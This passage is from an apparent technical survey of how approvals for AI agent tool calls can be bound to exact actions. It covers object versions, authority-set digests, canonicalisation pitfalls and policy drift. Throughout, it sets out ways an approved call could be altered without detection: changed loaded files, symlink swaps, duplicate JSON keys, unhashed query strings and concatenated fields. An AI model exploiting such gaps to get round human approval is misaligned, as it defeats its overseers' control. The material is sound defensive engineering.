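Files and web pages, like supplier records, can change while the argument naming them stays the same. `invoices/may.pdf` refers to whatever file is stored at that path, and a link refers to whatever the website returns at the time. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, tested an approval token covering the principal, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry, and found that it couldn't detect a change in the call's effect when all of these stayed the same.

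As with the supplier record, the remedy is to add the object's version to the request. For a database record, the version can be a number that the database increases with every edit. For a file or a web page, it can be a digest of the contents.

The executor must also use the copy it checked. If it checks the version of V-17's record and then reads the record again to get the bank account, someone could edit the record between the two reads.

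*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) applies the idea to coding agents. A trusted broker identifies the object each request refers to and ties the approval to that object, the agent, the tool and the arguments. It looks the object up again when the agent uses the approval. An approval to create a file records that the file doesn't exist yet. An approval to make a commit, which is a saved snapshot of a repository, covers the current branch and the changes selected for the commit.

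An early version of Commey's broker covered only the arguments. While testing it, Commey found that an approved file name could start referring to a different file before the agent used the approval. In the finished system, removing the link to the object while still checking the exact arguments let two more of 74 test attacks succeed. The finished system's approvals still leave out most of the repository's other branches and any changes not selected for the commit, so Commey doesn't claim the same guarantee for operations such as merging two branches.

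Web pages are harder to cover. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies the race in browser agents, where a page changes just before a click takes effect. A digest of the click alone can't detect this, and a digest of the whole page would reject many harmless clicks, because advertisements and live prices change constantly.

### Files that load other files

Even an exact digest of a file's contents can miss a change if the file loads other files. Suppose the accounts team approves a payment script that reads its payees from a second file. Someone can add a payee to the second file without changing the script, and the script's digest will still match.

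Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, studied this problem in software deployment, where the approved file often contains little more than a command to run. The files that the command loads determine what the deployment does. In one test, Hossen edited one line in a settings file to lower the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. The approved policy file was unchanged, so its digest still matched.

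Hossen proposes a digest that covers the authority set *A*(*R*, *t*), which contains every file in repository *R* that the approved task *t* is configured to read. The set includes the approved file and every file it refers to, directly or through other files. The approval stores one digest for the whole set. To compute it, the checker sorts the file paths, writes each path next to the digest of that file's contents, and hashes the resulting list.

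Let *S* be the set of files that an approval actually covers. The approval is sound if it covers everything the task reads, and exact if it also covers nothing else:

sound: *S* ⊇ *A*(*R*, *t*)  
exact: *S* = *A*(*R*, *t*)

Some tools load every file in a folder. For these tools, a sound approval must also cover the list of files, because otherwise someone could add a new file without changing the existing ones.

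To measure how often this matters, Hossen examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories. Of these, 542 changed at least one file in the authority set, and 296 of those (54.6%) left the approved file unchanged. A digest of only the approved file would have missed all 296. None of the changes was an attack.

The percentage is uncertain, partly because one repository accounts for 130 of the 296 missed changes. Without that repository, the percentage falls to 43.6%. Resampling the repositories gives a 95% interval of 35.6% to 70.6%. Hossen selected repositories in which the approved file loads others, and counted every change to a file, including harmless ones. The figures therefore show that the problem is common in projects of this kind, but they don't give a rate for software projects in general.

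Finding the authority set is harder than computing its digest. Hossen assembled 30 candidate sets and checked every reference by hand. Eight sets needed no changes, 12 needed corrections, and Hossen excluded the other ten, mostly because they couldn't be completed.

Coding agents also had trouble choosing which files to cover. Hossen asked Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code to produce approval digests for four tasks. Of 62 results, 61 had correctly computed digests, and 59 covered all the necessary files. But two of Claude Code's digests for a deployment with Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud services, covered none of the 42 Terraform files. Across 16 attempts at that task, the two agents chose five different sets of files.

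A correct digest therefore doesn't show that the agent chose the right files. Hossen recommends that trusted code compute the digest and treat the agent's list only as a suggestion. That code can check the list against the tool's record of what it loads, a reviewed list in the repository, or a rule that covers whole folders.

### Changes between one tool call and the next

An approved call can also depend on something the agent read earlier. The accounts agent reads the payments handbook before it proposes a payment, and someone could change the handbook in between. *Mind the Gap* introduced a benchmark for this problem, TOCTOU-Bench (short for "time of check to time of use"). It contains 66 tasks from AgentDojo that need at least two tool calls, 56 of which were labelled by hand as having a possible gap between reading something and relying on it.

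The paper also reports separate tests of its three defences using GPT-4o, now an old model. Rewording the user's request reduced the number of plans with such a gap from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls found 25% of the gaps in the benchmark's reference plans and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. Combining risky pairs into a single tool shortened the average gap in the benchmark's Slack tasks from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

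Shortening the gap helps when the agent runs without stopping, but it helps less when a person has to approve the second call, because approval alone may take minutes or hours. Adding the handbook's version to the request would detect a change however long approval took. But the gateway would first have to know that the payment depended on the handbook, and the monitor's low detection rate suggests that tool descriptions alone don't give it enough information.

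### What it costs to cover more

Each field added to the digest is another way for a valid approval to stop matching. If the request includes the version of supplier V-17's whole record, correcting the supplier's phone number cancels the approval. Covering only the bank account avoids this, but someone must decide in advance which parts of the record affect the payment.

Hossen's data show the trade-off for standing approvals, which are meant to remain valid while a repository changes:

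| What the approval covers | Commits that require a new approval | Relevant changes missed |
|---|---|---|
| The approved file | 246 of 5,251 | 296 |
| The authority set | 542 of 5,251 | 0 |
| The whole repository | All 5,251 | 0 |

A digest of the whole repository is always sound, but it is exact only if the task reads every file. In these repositories, it would have required a new approval after each of the 4,709 commits that changed nothing the task reads.

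Covering the whole repository is better when the system will use an approval once and soon. The executor can run the exact snapshot the person approved, so later commits don't affect the run. Hossen recommends this wherever a task can run from a fixed commit. For approvals that must last longer, Hossen recommends covering the authority set.

The authority set also requires new approval more often in some projects than in others. For policy files, it would have required new approval on 20 of 1,034 commits, or about 2%. For local actions, which are reusable steps in a project's automated workflows, it would have done so on 131 of 277 commits, or 47%. At that rate, a standing approval saves little work compared with approving each run separately.

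## How does normalisation go wrong?

A model can write the same payment in different ways, such as by putting the amount before or after the payee, or by writing 20 as 20.00. The gateway therefore normalises each call into a canonical form before hashing it, so that harmless differences don't cancel an approval. Normalisation goes wrong when it leaves a harmless difference in place or removes one that changes what the call does.

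### False matches and false mismatches

A false match occurs when two materially different calls, such as the 20-euro and 2,000-euro payments, receive the same digest. SHA-256 cannot distinguish the calls if normalisation has already given them the same bytes. A false mismatch occurs when two equivalent calls receive different digests, so the executor refuses a payment the employee approved.

Let *E* be the set of all pairs of calls that have the same effect, and *M* the set of all pairs that the normaliser gives the same canonical form. Then

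false matches = *M* \ *E*  
false mismatches = *E* \ *M*

where the backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". Making the normaliser ignore one more difference can only add pairs to *M*. If an added pair has the same effect, there is one false mismatch fewer. If it has different effects, there is one false match more. Trimming spaces from the end of every argument, for example, repairs a call in which the model left a stray space after a payee's name, but it also merges two passwords that differ only in a final space.

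A normaliser with *M* = *E* would make neither mistake, but *E* depends on the tool. The order of recipients rarely matters in an email, while the order of steps does matter in a software deployment, so no single set of rules can be right for both.

Brömme (2026), in *Canonicalization Failures as a Recurring Vulnerability Class*, found the same two faults in blockchains, signed documents and software supply chains. Brömme's condition for a sound encoding is that each object *x* has exactly one valid code:

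dec⁻¹({*x*}) = {enc(*x*)}

Here enc writes an object as bytes, dec reads bytes as an object, and the left-hand side is the set of all byte sequences that dec reads as *x*. The condition fails if several byte sequences stand for one object, which leads to false mismatches, or if one byte sequence stands for several objects, which leads to false matches. This condition is stricter than determinism. For example, an encoder that always writes one half as "1/2" is deterministic, but the encoding isn't canonical if the decoder also accepts "2/4".

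Engineers have many names for cases of the first fault, such as "transaction malleability" in Bitcoin, and hardly any for the second. Brömme didn't measure how often either occurs, but suggests that auditors look harder for the second.

### The JSON Canonicalization Scheme

Most tool calls carry their arguments in JSON, and Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define a canonical form for it, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS). They published it in June 2020 as an informational document, so it isn't an official internet standard, but both Microsoft's approval design and Agent Step-Up, the system by Kodathala and colleagues, specify it. JCS works as follows:

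- It removes the spaces and line breaks between the parts of the JSON text.
- It sorts the keys of every object, including nested ones, and leaves the order of arrays alone.
- It writes each number as JavaScript would, after reading it as a double-precision value, the 64-bit format that most programs use for decimals.
- It writes quotation marks, backslashes and control characters in strings in one fixed way, and leaves all other characters unchanged.
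- It doesn't allow an object to contain the same key twice.
- It encodes the result as UTF-8 bytes.

The arguments `{"payee":"V-17", "amount":20.00, "currency":"EUR"}` therefore become `{"amount":20,"currency":"EUR","payee":"V-17"}`, whatever order the model wrote them in. Other pairs of inputs are less straightforward:

| Two inputs | Same form under JCS? | Do they mean the same to the tool? |
|---|---|---|
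| Same keys and values in a different order | Yes | Yes, if the tool reads its arguments by name |
| `20` and `20.00` | Yes | Yes for a payment, but not for a measurement whose decimal places show its precision |
| `20` and `"20"` | No | Only if the tool converts text to numbers |
| `9007199254740992` and `9007199254740993` | Yes, if the parser rounds to double precision | No |
| A field set to `null` and the same field left out | No | It depends on the tool |
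| `é` as one character and as `e` plus an accent | No | Usually |
| `"10²"` and `"102"` | No | No |

Large integers can cause a false match because a double-precision value has only 53 bits of precision. Just above 2⁵³ (9007199254740992), a double can hold only even integers, so a parser rounds 9007199254740993 down to 9007199254740992. Suppose these two numbers identify different invoices. A gateway that parses them as doubles gives both the same digest. If the payment tool then reads the original text with exact integers, as a Python program would, an approval for one invoice also allows payment of the other.

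Rundgren and colleagues require developers to write such numbers as strings. They expect the same for money, because binary fractions can't represent most decimal amounts exactly. But strings bring back the opposite problem, where equal amounts don't match, because JCS treats `"20"` and `"20.00"` as different. A payment tool can avoid both problems by requiring exactly two decimal places or by taking a whole number of cents.

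In *Same Data, Different Bytes*, Gao and Clark (2026) add a check that catches the rounding. Their program reads each number as an exact decimal, produces the JCS output, and reads that output back. If any number has changed, it reports a loss of precision and produces no digest. It accepts 0.1, because the decimal is the same after the round trip, but would refuse 9007199254740993.

### What false mismatches cost

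Gao and Clark also measured what happens when normalisation is too strict. They studied datasets that agents pass to one another, where one agent may rewrite 34 as 34.0. The existing checksum ignored key order and spacing but not changes like this. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to check a forwarded copy against the owner's record before answering a question from it. When the copy was equivalent but written differently, the models accepted it and answered correctly in 28.5% of trials with the existing checksum and 98.8% with the new identifier.

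The new rules also rejected altered data slightly more often, in 97.4% of trials instead of 93.8%. That result is weak evidence about false matches, because the new rules count every alteration tested as a change. Gao and Clark warn that merging 34 and 34.0 is wrong where the extra decimal place shows a measurement's precision.

Each false mismatch means the user gets another approval prompt for the same payment. Frequent prompts encourage careless clicking, so overly strict normalisation also weakens security.

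### Duplicate keys and missing values

The rule against duplicate keys prevents a particularly bad false match. JSON parsers handle an object such as `{"amount":20,"amount":2000}` differently. Some keep the first value, some keep the last, and some report an error. If the gateway's parser keeps the first and the tool's parser keeps the last, the digest covers 20 euros and the tool pays 2,000. The gateway has to detect the duplicate while parsing, because many standard parsers silently discard one of the values and the canonicaliser then receives an object with no trace of the duplicate.

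A null value is harder to judge because its meaning varies. Suppose a tool called `update_supplier` changes only the fields it receives. Leaving out `spending_limit` keeps V-17's limit as it is, while setting `spending_limit` to null removes the limit. JCS keeps the null, so these calls have different digests. A normaliser that drops nulls would give them the same digest, and a call approved only to correct a phone number could then remove the spending limit too.

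Nomad, a service for moving assets between blockchains, lost over 190 million dollars in August 2022 because it confused a missing value with a real one. Brömme explains that its storage returned zero for any message it had no record of, and a software update had marked zero as a confirmed value, so forged messages counted as confirmed. An auditor had reported a related weakness that June and rated it low risk. An approval store likewise must not treat a missing record as an approval.

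### Unicode normalisation

Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, has two ways to write é. The composed form is a single character, and the decomposed form is a plain e followed by a separate accent. The two look identical but have different bytes.

Unicode defines several normalisation forms to deal with this. Normalisation Form C (NFC) turns the decomposed é into the composed one. By design, JCS does no Unicode normalisation, and Rundgren and colleagues require every component to preserve strings exactly. If a component between the gateway and the executor rewrites the é in a supplier's name, such as "Café Noir", the digests differ and the executor refuses the call. This design allows some false mismatches so that JCS never changes a string's contents.

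Gao and Clark apply NFC before JCS. This suits ordinary text but can create duplicate keys, since an object may contain two keys that differ only in whether é is composed or decomposed. Their program therefore checks for duplicates before and after normalising. NFC is also unsafe for some file names. Most Linux file systems treat the two spellings of `café.pdf` as different files, so an approval to delete one would match a call to delete the other.

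Normalisation Form KC (NFKC) replaces many characters with plainer ones. Full-width letters become ordinary letters and superscript digits become ordinary digits, so "10²" becomes "102". This helps a search engine find both forms when someone types plain characters, but it changes an order for "10² screws" from 100 screws to 102. If the executor compares digests of the normalised text, the two orders match. If it runs the normalised text, it sends the supplier an order that the agent never wrote.

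A system that hashes retrieved passages has to make the same choice. Neither NFC nor NFKC merges characters that look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic letters a, so strings that differ only in these characters keep different digests, but a user may not be able to tell them apart on the approval screen.

### Paths and symbolic links

JSON rules treat a file path as an ordinary string, but many strings can refer to the same file. `/work/invoices/../invoices/may.pdf` usually means `/work/invoices/may.pdf`, because `..` stands for the parent folder. Agent Step-Up makes each path absolute and resolves it against the agent's working folder before hashing.

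Normalising a path by editing its text can produce the wrong path if the original contains a symbolic link. Suppose `/work/invoices` is a link to `/archive/2026`. The folder above it is then `/archive`, so the path in the example leads to `/archive/invoices/may.pdf`, not `/work/invoices/may.pdf`. A normaliser that deletes `invoices/..` would cause a false match. To avoid this, the normaliser has to follow the links on the machine where the file is stored.

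For this reason, Kodathala and colleagues resolve links only when the executor runs on the gateway's own machine. If it runs elsewhere, the gateway can't determine where a link leads, so the executor needs its own check, like the one in Leong's monitor. In one scripted test, they changed a link's target after approval. The changed call always ran when the approval named only the run or session, and never when it was bound to the exact call.

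### Letter case, email addresses and commands

Whether letter case matters depends on the system that receives the value. Linux normally treats `May.pdf` and `may.pdf` as two files, while Windows treats them as one. Case doesn't matter in a web server's name, but it may matter in the rest of a web address.

Brömme gives the example of a trading application that treats the currency names "USDC" and "usdc" as the same. If users sign the text as typed, one order can have two digests and two valid signatures. Brömme suggests converting the name to lower case before hashing and rejecting anything outside the basic English character set, where lower-casing is more complicated.

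Agent Step-Up converts email addresses to lower case and writes international domain names in their standard ASCII encoding. This is safe for the domain, but email standards let the receiving server distinguish upper and lower case in the part before the @ sign, although very few servers do. An approval for `j.smith` could in principle match a message to a different person at `J.Smith`. Most companies would reasonably accept that risk to avoid constant false mismatches.

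For shell commands, Agent Step-Up hashes a list of separate arguments instead of one string. `["rm", "old invoices"]` deletes one file with a space in its name, while `["rm", "old", "invoices"]` deletes two files. If the normaliser joined each list with spaces, both would become `rm old invoices`. The list also lets the executor start the program directly, without a shell that might interpret special characters in the arguments.

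### The missing query string in Agent Step-Up

Agent Step-Up reduces a web address to its scheme (such as `https`), host, port and path. It rejects addresses with a user name before the host, which people can easily mistake for the host itself. The reduced form leaves out the query string, the part after the question mark, and this can contain the most important details of a request. These two addresses have the same reduced form:

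```
https://pay.example/transfer?to=V-17&amount=20
https://pay.example/transfer?to=V-17&amount=2000
```

Kodathala and colleagues say the request they hash contains the tool, the class of effect, the typed arguments, the targets, the principal, the session, the agent, the claimed origin, and the times of issue and expiry. They normalise web addresses in the arguments before hashing. The request has no separate field for a web address's query string, so on this description only the normalised address can bind it.

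The consequences depend on which copy of the address the system uses. In the main design, the gateway runs the stored request. If that request contains only the reduced address, the query string never reaches the website, so the tool may fail but the agent can't alter the amount. The mode in which the gateway issues a signed token is more exposed, because a receiving service that applies the same reduction before comparing digests will accept a changed query string.

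The simplest remedy is to keep the query string exactly as written. Sorting its parameters would avoid some false mismatches, but some websites depend on parameter order or repeated names. A tool can also take the payee and amount as separate typed arguments and build the URL itself, so the digest covers both.

### Faramesh's printed trace

Fatmi normalises much more aggressively in Faramesh, the control layer that recognises duplicate requests by digest. Fatmi prints a trace in which three versions of an email request receive the same canonical form. One is the plain request, another lists the same fields in a different order, and the third has a trailing space in the body text (`"ok "` instead of `"ok"`) and an extra field, `"meta":{"x":null}`. The canonical form omits both the space and the extra field.

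Dropping the space is harmless in this email, but it would not be in a password, in a file that has to match an existing checksum, or in Markdown, a text format where two spaces at the end of a line create a line break. Trimming every string would therefore be wrong for some tools, but trimming only the body of an email is reasonable.

The extra field is more worrying, because the trace doesn't show why it disappeared. Faramesh may drop `meta` because it contains only a null, or because the email tool has no such field. Under the second rule, any unknown field would be left out of the digest, whatever its value. If the tool later gained a field with that name, or already read one that the schema omitted by mistake, the field's contents could change without affecting the approval.

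Both omissions are much safer if the executor runs the canonical form, because then the tool never receives what the normaliser removed. Fatmi's account is unclear on whether it does. In the description of the control flow, Faramesh forwards the canonical action to execution, but in the architecture section, Fatmi writes that the component making the decision does not relay the contents of calls. If the executor takes the agent's original request and only checks its digest, the space and the extra field still reach the tool.

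Faramesh also merges requests that use different words. In another of Fatmi's examples, a call to `deploy` the payments service, a call to `release` it, and the English sentence "Deploy the payments service to production" all receive the same canonical form. A policy author can then write one rule for all three. But using that form for approvals assumes the words mean the same thing, and at some companies deploying software means installing it, while releasing it means making it available to customers.

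Fatmi's determinism test produced a single hash across 10,000 trials. This test would detect a false mismatch, but it can't show whether the merging is correct, because a broken normaliser that gave every call the same digest would also pass.

### Fields that run together

A false match can also arise after every field has its correct form, when the program joins the fields for hashing. Brömme illustrates this with the word "malleability", which could come from "malle" and "ability" or from "mall" and "eability". In the accounts example, suppose the gateway joins the payee and the amount without a separator:

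```
"V-17" + "20"   →  V-1720
"V-1"  + "720"  →  V-1720
```

If normalisation joins fields without a separator, an approval to pay V-17 20 euros also covers a payment of 720 euros to V-1, because both become `V-1720`. Adding a separator such as a comma works only if no field can contain a comma. It is more reliable to write the length of each field before its contents, which gives `4:V-17` and `2:20` for one payment and `3:V-1` and `3:720` for the other.

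A canonical JSON object also solves the problem, because its quotation marks and keys show where each field begins and ends, so nobody can reinterpret the end of one field as the beginning of another. Kodathala and colleagues use one for the challenge that the user's phone signs.

### When two programs disagree

Two programs can produce different bytes even when their developers believe they follow the same scheme. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit specifies JCS for its approvals but formats decimal numbers as Python does, so it writes 20.0 as `20.0`, while JCS requires `20`. The project documents this difference. Kodathala and colleagues tried five sample numbers and found that three would have had a different digest in a verifier written in another language.

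This fault makes the gateway and the verifier compute different digests for the same call, so the verifier fails closed and rejects a payment that someone approved. An altered payment would pass only if it had the same digest as the approved one, and the number format doesn't cause that. Approvals become unreliable whenever the gateway and the verifier use different programming languages.

However, a false mismatch can fail open when a system uses digests to recognise requests it has already handled, because a new digest makes an old request look new. Faramesh uses digests to block duplicates. If its normaliser missed the equivalence of `"100"` and `"0100"` in an amount field, it would treat a retried payment as a new one and the company could pay twice. Brömme cites an example of this problem from Cosmos, a family of blockchains, and considers double processing the most common way that multiple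 encodings undermine replay protection.

Signatures can have the same problem. ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, produces a pair of numbers (*r*, *s*). For a fixed public number *n*, the pair (*r*, *n* − *s*) is also a valid signature on the same message, and anyone can compute it without the private key. In Brömme's worked example with *n* = 23, the two signatures are (8, 18) and (8, 5). An executor that recognised used approvals by their signatures would accept the second as a new approval. The executor can avoid this by recording the approval's identifier instead, or by accepting only signatures in which *s* is at most *n*/2.

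### Rules for a safer normaliser

Trusted code should parse each call once and use the resulting object for everything that follows. If the approval check and the tool each parse the original text, they may interpret it differently, for example when a key appears twice. Brömme cites an analysis of 14 software frameworks for SAML, a standard for logging in to websites. In 11 of them, an attacker could rearrange a signed document so that the signature check read one part and the application read another.

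Every tool also needs a closed schema, a complete list of the arguments it accepts. Agent Step-Up refuses a call with an unknown argument, which avoids the choice between hashing the argument and dropping it. It also allows at most one amount and one currency per call and never adds amounts together, so an attacker can't hide a large payment by including a second, negative amount.

The schema should give each argument a type that determines its normalisation, such as a whole number, a file path or an email address. Brömme rates fixed-size integers and true-or-false values as low risk, because equal values have equal bytes. Free text, numbers written as text and lists whose order doesn't matter carry a high risk and need explicit rules. The program should convert types only after hashing. Rundgren and colleagues show that if a parser immediately turns the string `"055"` into an integer, it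 later writes it back as `"55"`, which changes the digest.

Where possible, the executor should run the same object that the gateway hashed. Where it has to accept a call from outside, Brömme recommends normalising only when creating the approval and rejecting any non-canonical form when verifying it. The executor can detect non-canonical forms by decoding the bytes it received, re-encoding the result, and checking that the output matches the original bytes. Silently correcting these forms would let several versions of one approved call stay in use.

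Developers will sometimes need to correct the normalisation rules, so the approval record should name the normaliser's version. Gao and Clark publish the name of their processing rules next to each identifier, and a verifier with different rules reports that it can't make the comparison. This is more useful than an unexplained mismatch, which looks the same as an attack. AegisAgent's *ADR-0003* (2026), a design record for a toolkit that binds approvals to actions, similarly names its scheme `aegis-jcs-1`.

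AegisAgent needs four programs, written in Python, Go, TypeScript and Rust, to compute identical hashes for the same action. Developers of such systems should run the same test calls through every implementation and compare the bytes as well as the digests. Rundgren and colleagues give a good test for key order that uses an emoji and a Hebrew letter as keys. JCS puts the emoji first because it sorts by the 16-bit units that JavaScript uses for text, while a program that sorts by UTF-8 bytes puts the Hebrew letter first. The tests should also include pairs of calls that must have different digests, such as 20 euros for V-17 and 720 euros for V-1, because comparing implementations can't reveal a false match that they all share.

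## What happens when the policy changes after approval?

A company's rules may change after an employee approves a call, which can give the executor good reason to refuse the call even if it is unaltered. Policy-version drift is a difference between the policy under which someone approved a call and the policy in force when the call runs.

Suppose policy p12 lets any accounts employee approve payments of up to 50 euros and sends larger ones to the finance director. At 14:00 an employee approves the 20-euro payment to V-17. At 14:10 the company activates p13, which lowers the limit for employees. At 14:20 the executor receives the call.

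### Four rules for an old approval

The executor could treat the old approval in four ways. Which one is right depends on whether p13 lowers the limit to 30 euros, which still covers this payment, or to 10 euros, which doesn't.

| Rule | New limit of 30 euros | New limit of 10 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Honour the old approval | Pays | Pays, although the payment now needs the finance director |
| Reject any version mismatch | Refuses, although the employee may still approve this payment | Refuses |
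| Re-evaluate under the current policy | Pays | Refuses, and the invoice stays unpaid |
| Re-evaluate, and ask again only if the outcome changes | Pays | Asks the finance director |

Honouring the old approval is predictable, but the company then can't stop a waiting payment by tightening its rules. OWASP calls this failure "Workflow Authorization Drift" (cited in Shajari, 2026, *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*). In OWASP's example, a purchasing agent obtains authorisation, the user's spending limit goes down, and the agent completes the purchase with the old token.

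Rejecting any mismatch is safe and simple. SecureClaw's digest has this effect when the request includes the policy version, because every policy edit then changes the digest. But if p13 only changes the rules on travel expenses, employees must approve every waiting payment again for no benefit.

Re-evaluating under the current policy avoids those prompts, but it fails if the policy engine's input shows only that an approval exists. With a limit of 10 euros, the input must also show that the approver was an employee and not the finance director.

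The fourth rule is the best default for most calls, but it needs a careful definition of "outcome". Both policies might return "approval required" for the same payment but name different approvers. The gateway should compare the whole decision, including who must approve and on what conditions.

The approval record should store the policy version next to the call's digest so that the executor can apply either of the last two rules. If the version is only inside the digest, the executor can't tell whether the policy changed, in which case it should re-evaluate the call, or the amount changed, in which case it should refuse outright.

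Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested similar rules in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*. In one scenario, an agent proposes an 80-pound refund under a limit of 100 pounds. Lowering the limit to 90 pounds creates a version conflict, because a recorded version has changed. Lowering it to 50 pounds also creates a decision conflict, because the refund is no longer justified. Their system, ATR, records the conditions that justify an action and rechecks only those that a change affects.

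| Method | Invalid actions released | Valid actions sent back for replanning |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 0% |
| Replan after any version change | 0% | 100% |
| Recheck every condition | 0% | 0% |
| Recheck only the affected conditions (ATR) | 0% | 0% |

The test repeated 15 hand-written cases 210,000 times. Lyu and colleagues wrote both the rules and the expected answers, so the perfect scores show that the program follows those rules but don't show that real companies would write the right ones.

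With 4,093 recorded facts, selective rechecking took 9.3 microseconds, compared with about 2,600 for rechecking everything. But selective rechecking can release an invalid action if a link is missing from the record. When Lyu and colleagues removed the only link between a critical fact and the action in 10% of trials, ATR released about 10% of the invalid actions. Both methods take far less time than a person takes to approve a payment, so an accounts department would do better to recheck everything.

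*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an approval, which is a recorded decision by a person or an authorised agent, from an allowance, which is the controller's current permission to run the action. A relevant change ends the allowance but leaves the approval on record. The controller must then evaluate the action again before it can issue a new allowance.

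In a replay of 42 hand-written cases, 15 of the 23 actions that the final facts ruled out still took effect without this re-evaluation, compared with one when it was used. Re-evaluation also raised the number of proposals sent to a person from 5 of 43 to 14 of 43. The comparison is biased towards the new design, because the older one could not re-evaluate anything, but it does show that catching outdated approvals takes more of people's time.

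### What should identify a policy version?

A label such as "p12" identifies a policy only if someone changes the label with every edit. If an administrator changes the limit in the live file but forgets to update the label, the executor finds no mismatch. A digest of the rules avoids this problem because it changes whenever the rules change.

The digest should cover the full rule bundle, which includes every rule file, the files they import, the thresholds and the default values. Hashing only the main file would miss changes to the others, as Hossen found in software deployment.

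*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a control layer that puts a hash of the policy set in every response. An auditor can replay an old request under the policy set that matches the hash in its response, while live requests use the active set. A company using this layer therefore has to keep its old policy sets, since nobody can recover the rules from a hash.

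Digests are hard for people to read, and they don't show which of two policies is newer. An approval record can include a label for people and a digest for the executor. Correcting a spelling mistake in a comment changes the digest, but under the fourth rule this requires only a re-evaluation.

Other changes can invalidate an approval even if the rule bundle stays the same:

- **Argument schema.** If the payment tool starts reading amounts in cents, an approved amount of `20` becomes 20 cents.
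- **Normaliser.** A new version may produce different bytes for the same call.
- **Role data.** The employee may leave the accounts team at 14:05. The rules are the same, but this person no longer has authority to approve payments.
- **Effective dates.** The company may publish p13 on Monday and apply it from Friday, so the newest policy isn't always the one in force.

Changed tool definitions and scanner updates need version checks too. Bhadane and colleagues point out that a transition with badly written effective dates can leave a case under neither the old policy nor the new one. Their controller pauses such a case until someone decides which policy applies.

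### Faramesh's policy stamp

The signed artefact that Faramesh's executor requires contains the policy version and a digest of the system state at the time of the decision, as well as the call's digest. Fatmi treats each decision as a function of three inputs:

*d* = *f*(*A*, *P*, *S*)

Here *A* is the canonical action, *P* the policy and *S* the state. A change in *P* or *S* could change the decision *d*, so the executor rejects the artefact if either differs from its current value.

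In Fatmi's printed trace, Faramesh first defers an email until a person approves it. Replaying the request with the same policy and state gives the same decision. Replaying it after tightening the policy or changing the state gives a denial.

Fatmi also tried 50,000 times to execute actions under an outdated policy version, and no attempt succeeded. This shows that the executor compares versions. It is weaker evidence about how the executor handles a policy that changes while a call is executing, because by default the test program kept one policy version active throughout each run.

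The test also didn't measure how many valid approvals the check would refuse. The state in Fatmi's benchmarks was up to 512 kilobytes, and a change anywhere in it would change the digest. Bhadane and colleagues measured this effect in five cases where only irrelevant facts changed. A fingerprint of the whole state caused 74 re-evaluations and five unnecessary cancellations, while a fingerprint of only the relevant facts caused none. Both fingerprints detected all 15 outdated approvals in the main set of cases.

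Another weakness of the printed trace is that it identifies the state by a hash but the policy only by a label, `policies:v12`. Unless Faramesh ties that label to the contents of the policy bundle elsewhere, someone could edit the policy without changing the label.

### What a version gate can cost

A version gate refuses any action that isn't tied to the current policy version. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, tested one on teams of AI agents. During each task, they changed the policy to either authorise a forbidden action or forbid an authorised one. Each condition had 240 evaluations, and in 120 of them the current policy authorised an action the task required.

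| Condition | Passed the gate's binding check | Wrong commits | Authorised actions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents used the cached policy | Not measured | 120 of 240 | 0 of 120 |
| Agents reread the current policy | Not measured | 1 of 240 | 120 of 120 |
| Agents reread the policy, then a version gate checked the action | 170 of 240 | 0 of 240 | 83 of 120 |

Rereading the policy prevented all but one of the wrong commits. Adding the gate prevented the last one but also stopped 37 of the 120 authorised actions. One case in 240 is too few to show how much the gate improves safety, but the loss of useful work is clear.

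The agents had already read the current policy, so outdated decisions don't explain the 37 refusals. A more likely cause is errors in the proposals' lineage, the record of where their information came from, which the gate also checked. In a separate test, models recorded the lineage completely in 69% of cases, while trusted code did so in all of them. The accounts system should therefore have the gateway attach the policy version rather than rely on the model to copy it correctly.

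A second experiment tested what happens after a refusal. When agents submitted proposals based on the old policy, the gate blocked every wrong action, but none of the 120 authorised actions went through either. Still none went through when the agents got an error message and one chance to repair the proposal. When the agents instead wrote a new proposal from the current policy, all 120 went through.

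The models in the study, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old, and newer ones may be better at repairs. Even so, discarding the outdated proposal and starting again from the current policy is simple and worked every time.

### Two payments and one budget

An approval can also become outdated even if nobody edits the policy. Suppose p12 also limits the accounts department to 100 euros a day, and the department has already spent 70. Two agents each propose a payment of 20 euros at the same moment. Each would bring the total to 90 euros, so both pass the check, but together they bring it to 110 euros, which is over the limit.

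More generally, if *s* is the amount already spent, *B* the budget, and *a* and *b* the two payments, the problem arises when

*s* + *a* ≤ *B* and *s* + *b* ≤ *B*, but *s* + *a* + *b* > *B*.

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) separates the text of a policy from policy state, the changing facts the policy depends on, such as the amount already spent. A digest of the rules can't detect a change in policy state, because the rules stay the same. Ordinary database checks may also miss a conflict between two payments if they come from different bank accounts and so don't alter the same records.

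Waiting for a person makes this more likely. If an employee takes an hour to approve a payment, other payments may use up the budget in the meantime. Peng and Wu call the result a stale approval.

Peng and Wu's condition for correctness is policy-state serialisability. It requires that handling the calls one at a time, in some order, would have produced the same decisions, effects and final state. Any call that finished before another began must also come first in that order. For the *i*-th call in the order, *cᵢ*,

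*dᵢ* = *P*(*cᵢ*, *Sᵢ*)

*Sᵢ₊₁* = *E*(*Sᵢ*, *cᵢ*) if *dᵢ* is "allow", and *Sᵢ* otherwise

where *Sᵢ* is the policy state just before the call, *P* is the policy and *E* gives the state after the call takes effect. No order can justify both 20-euro payments. Whichever comes second starts from a total of 90 euros, so the policy must deny it.

Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, enforces this condition by protecting the state that a decision depends on. The system that holds the budget first declares which parts of the policy state each rule reads and each action changes. Peng and Wu call these parts scopes, and the accounts department's budget would be one. For each call, MasuGate then:

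1. works out which scopes the policy and the action use;
2. locks those scopes;
3. evaluates the policy on their current values;
4. carries out an allowed action and updates the state before releasing the locks.

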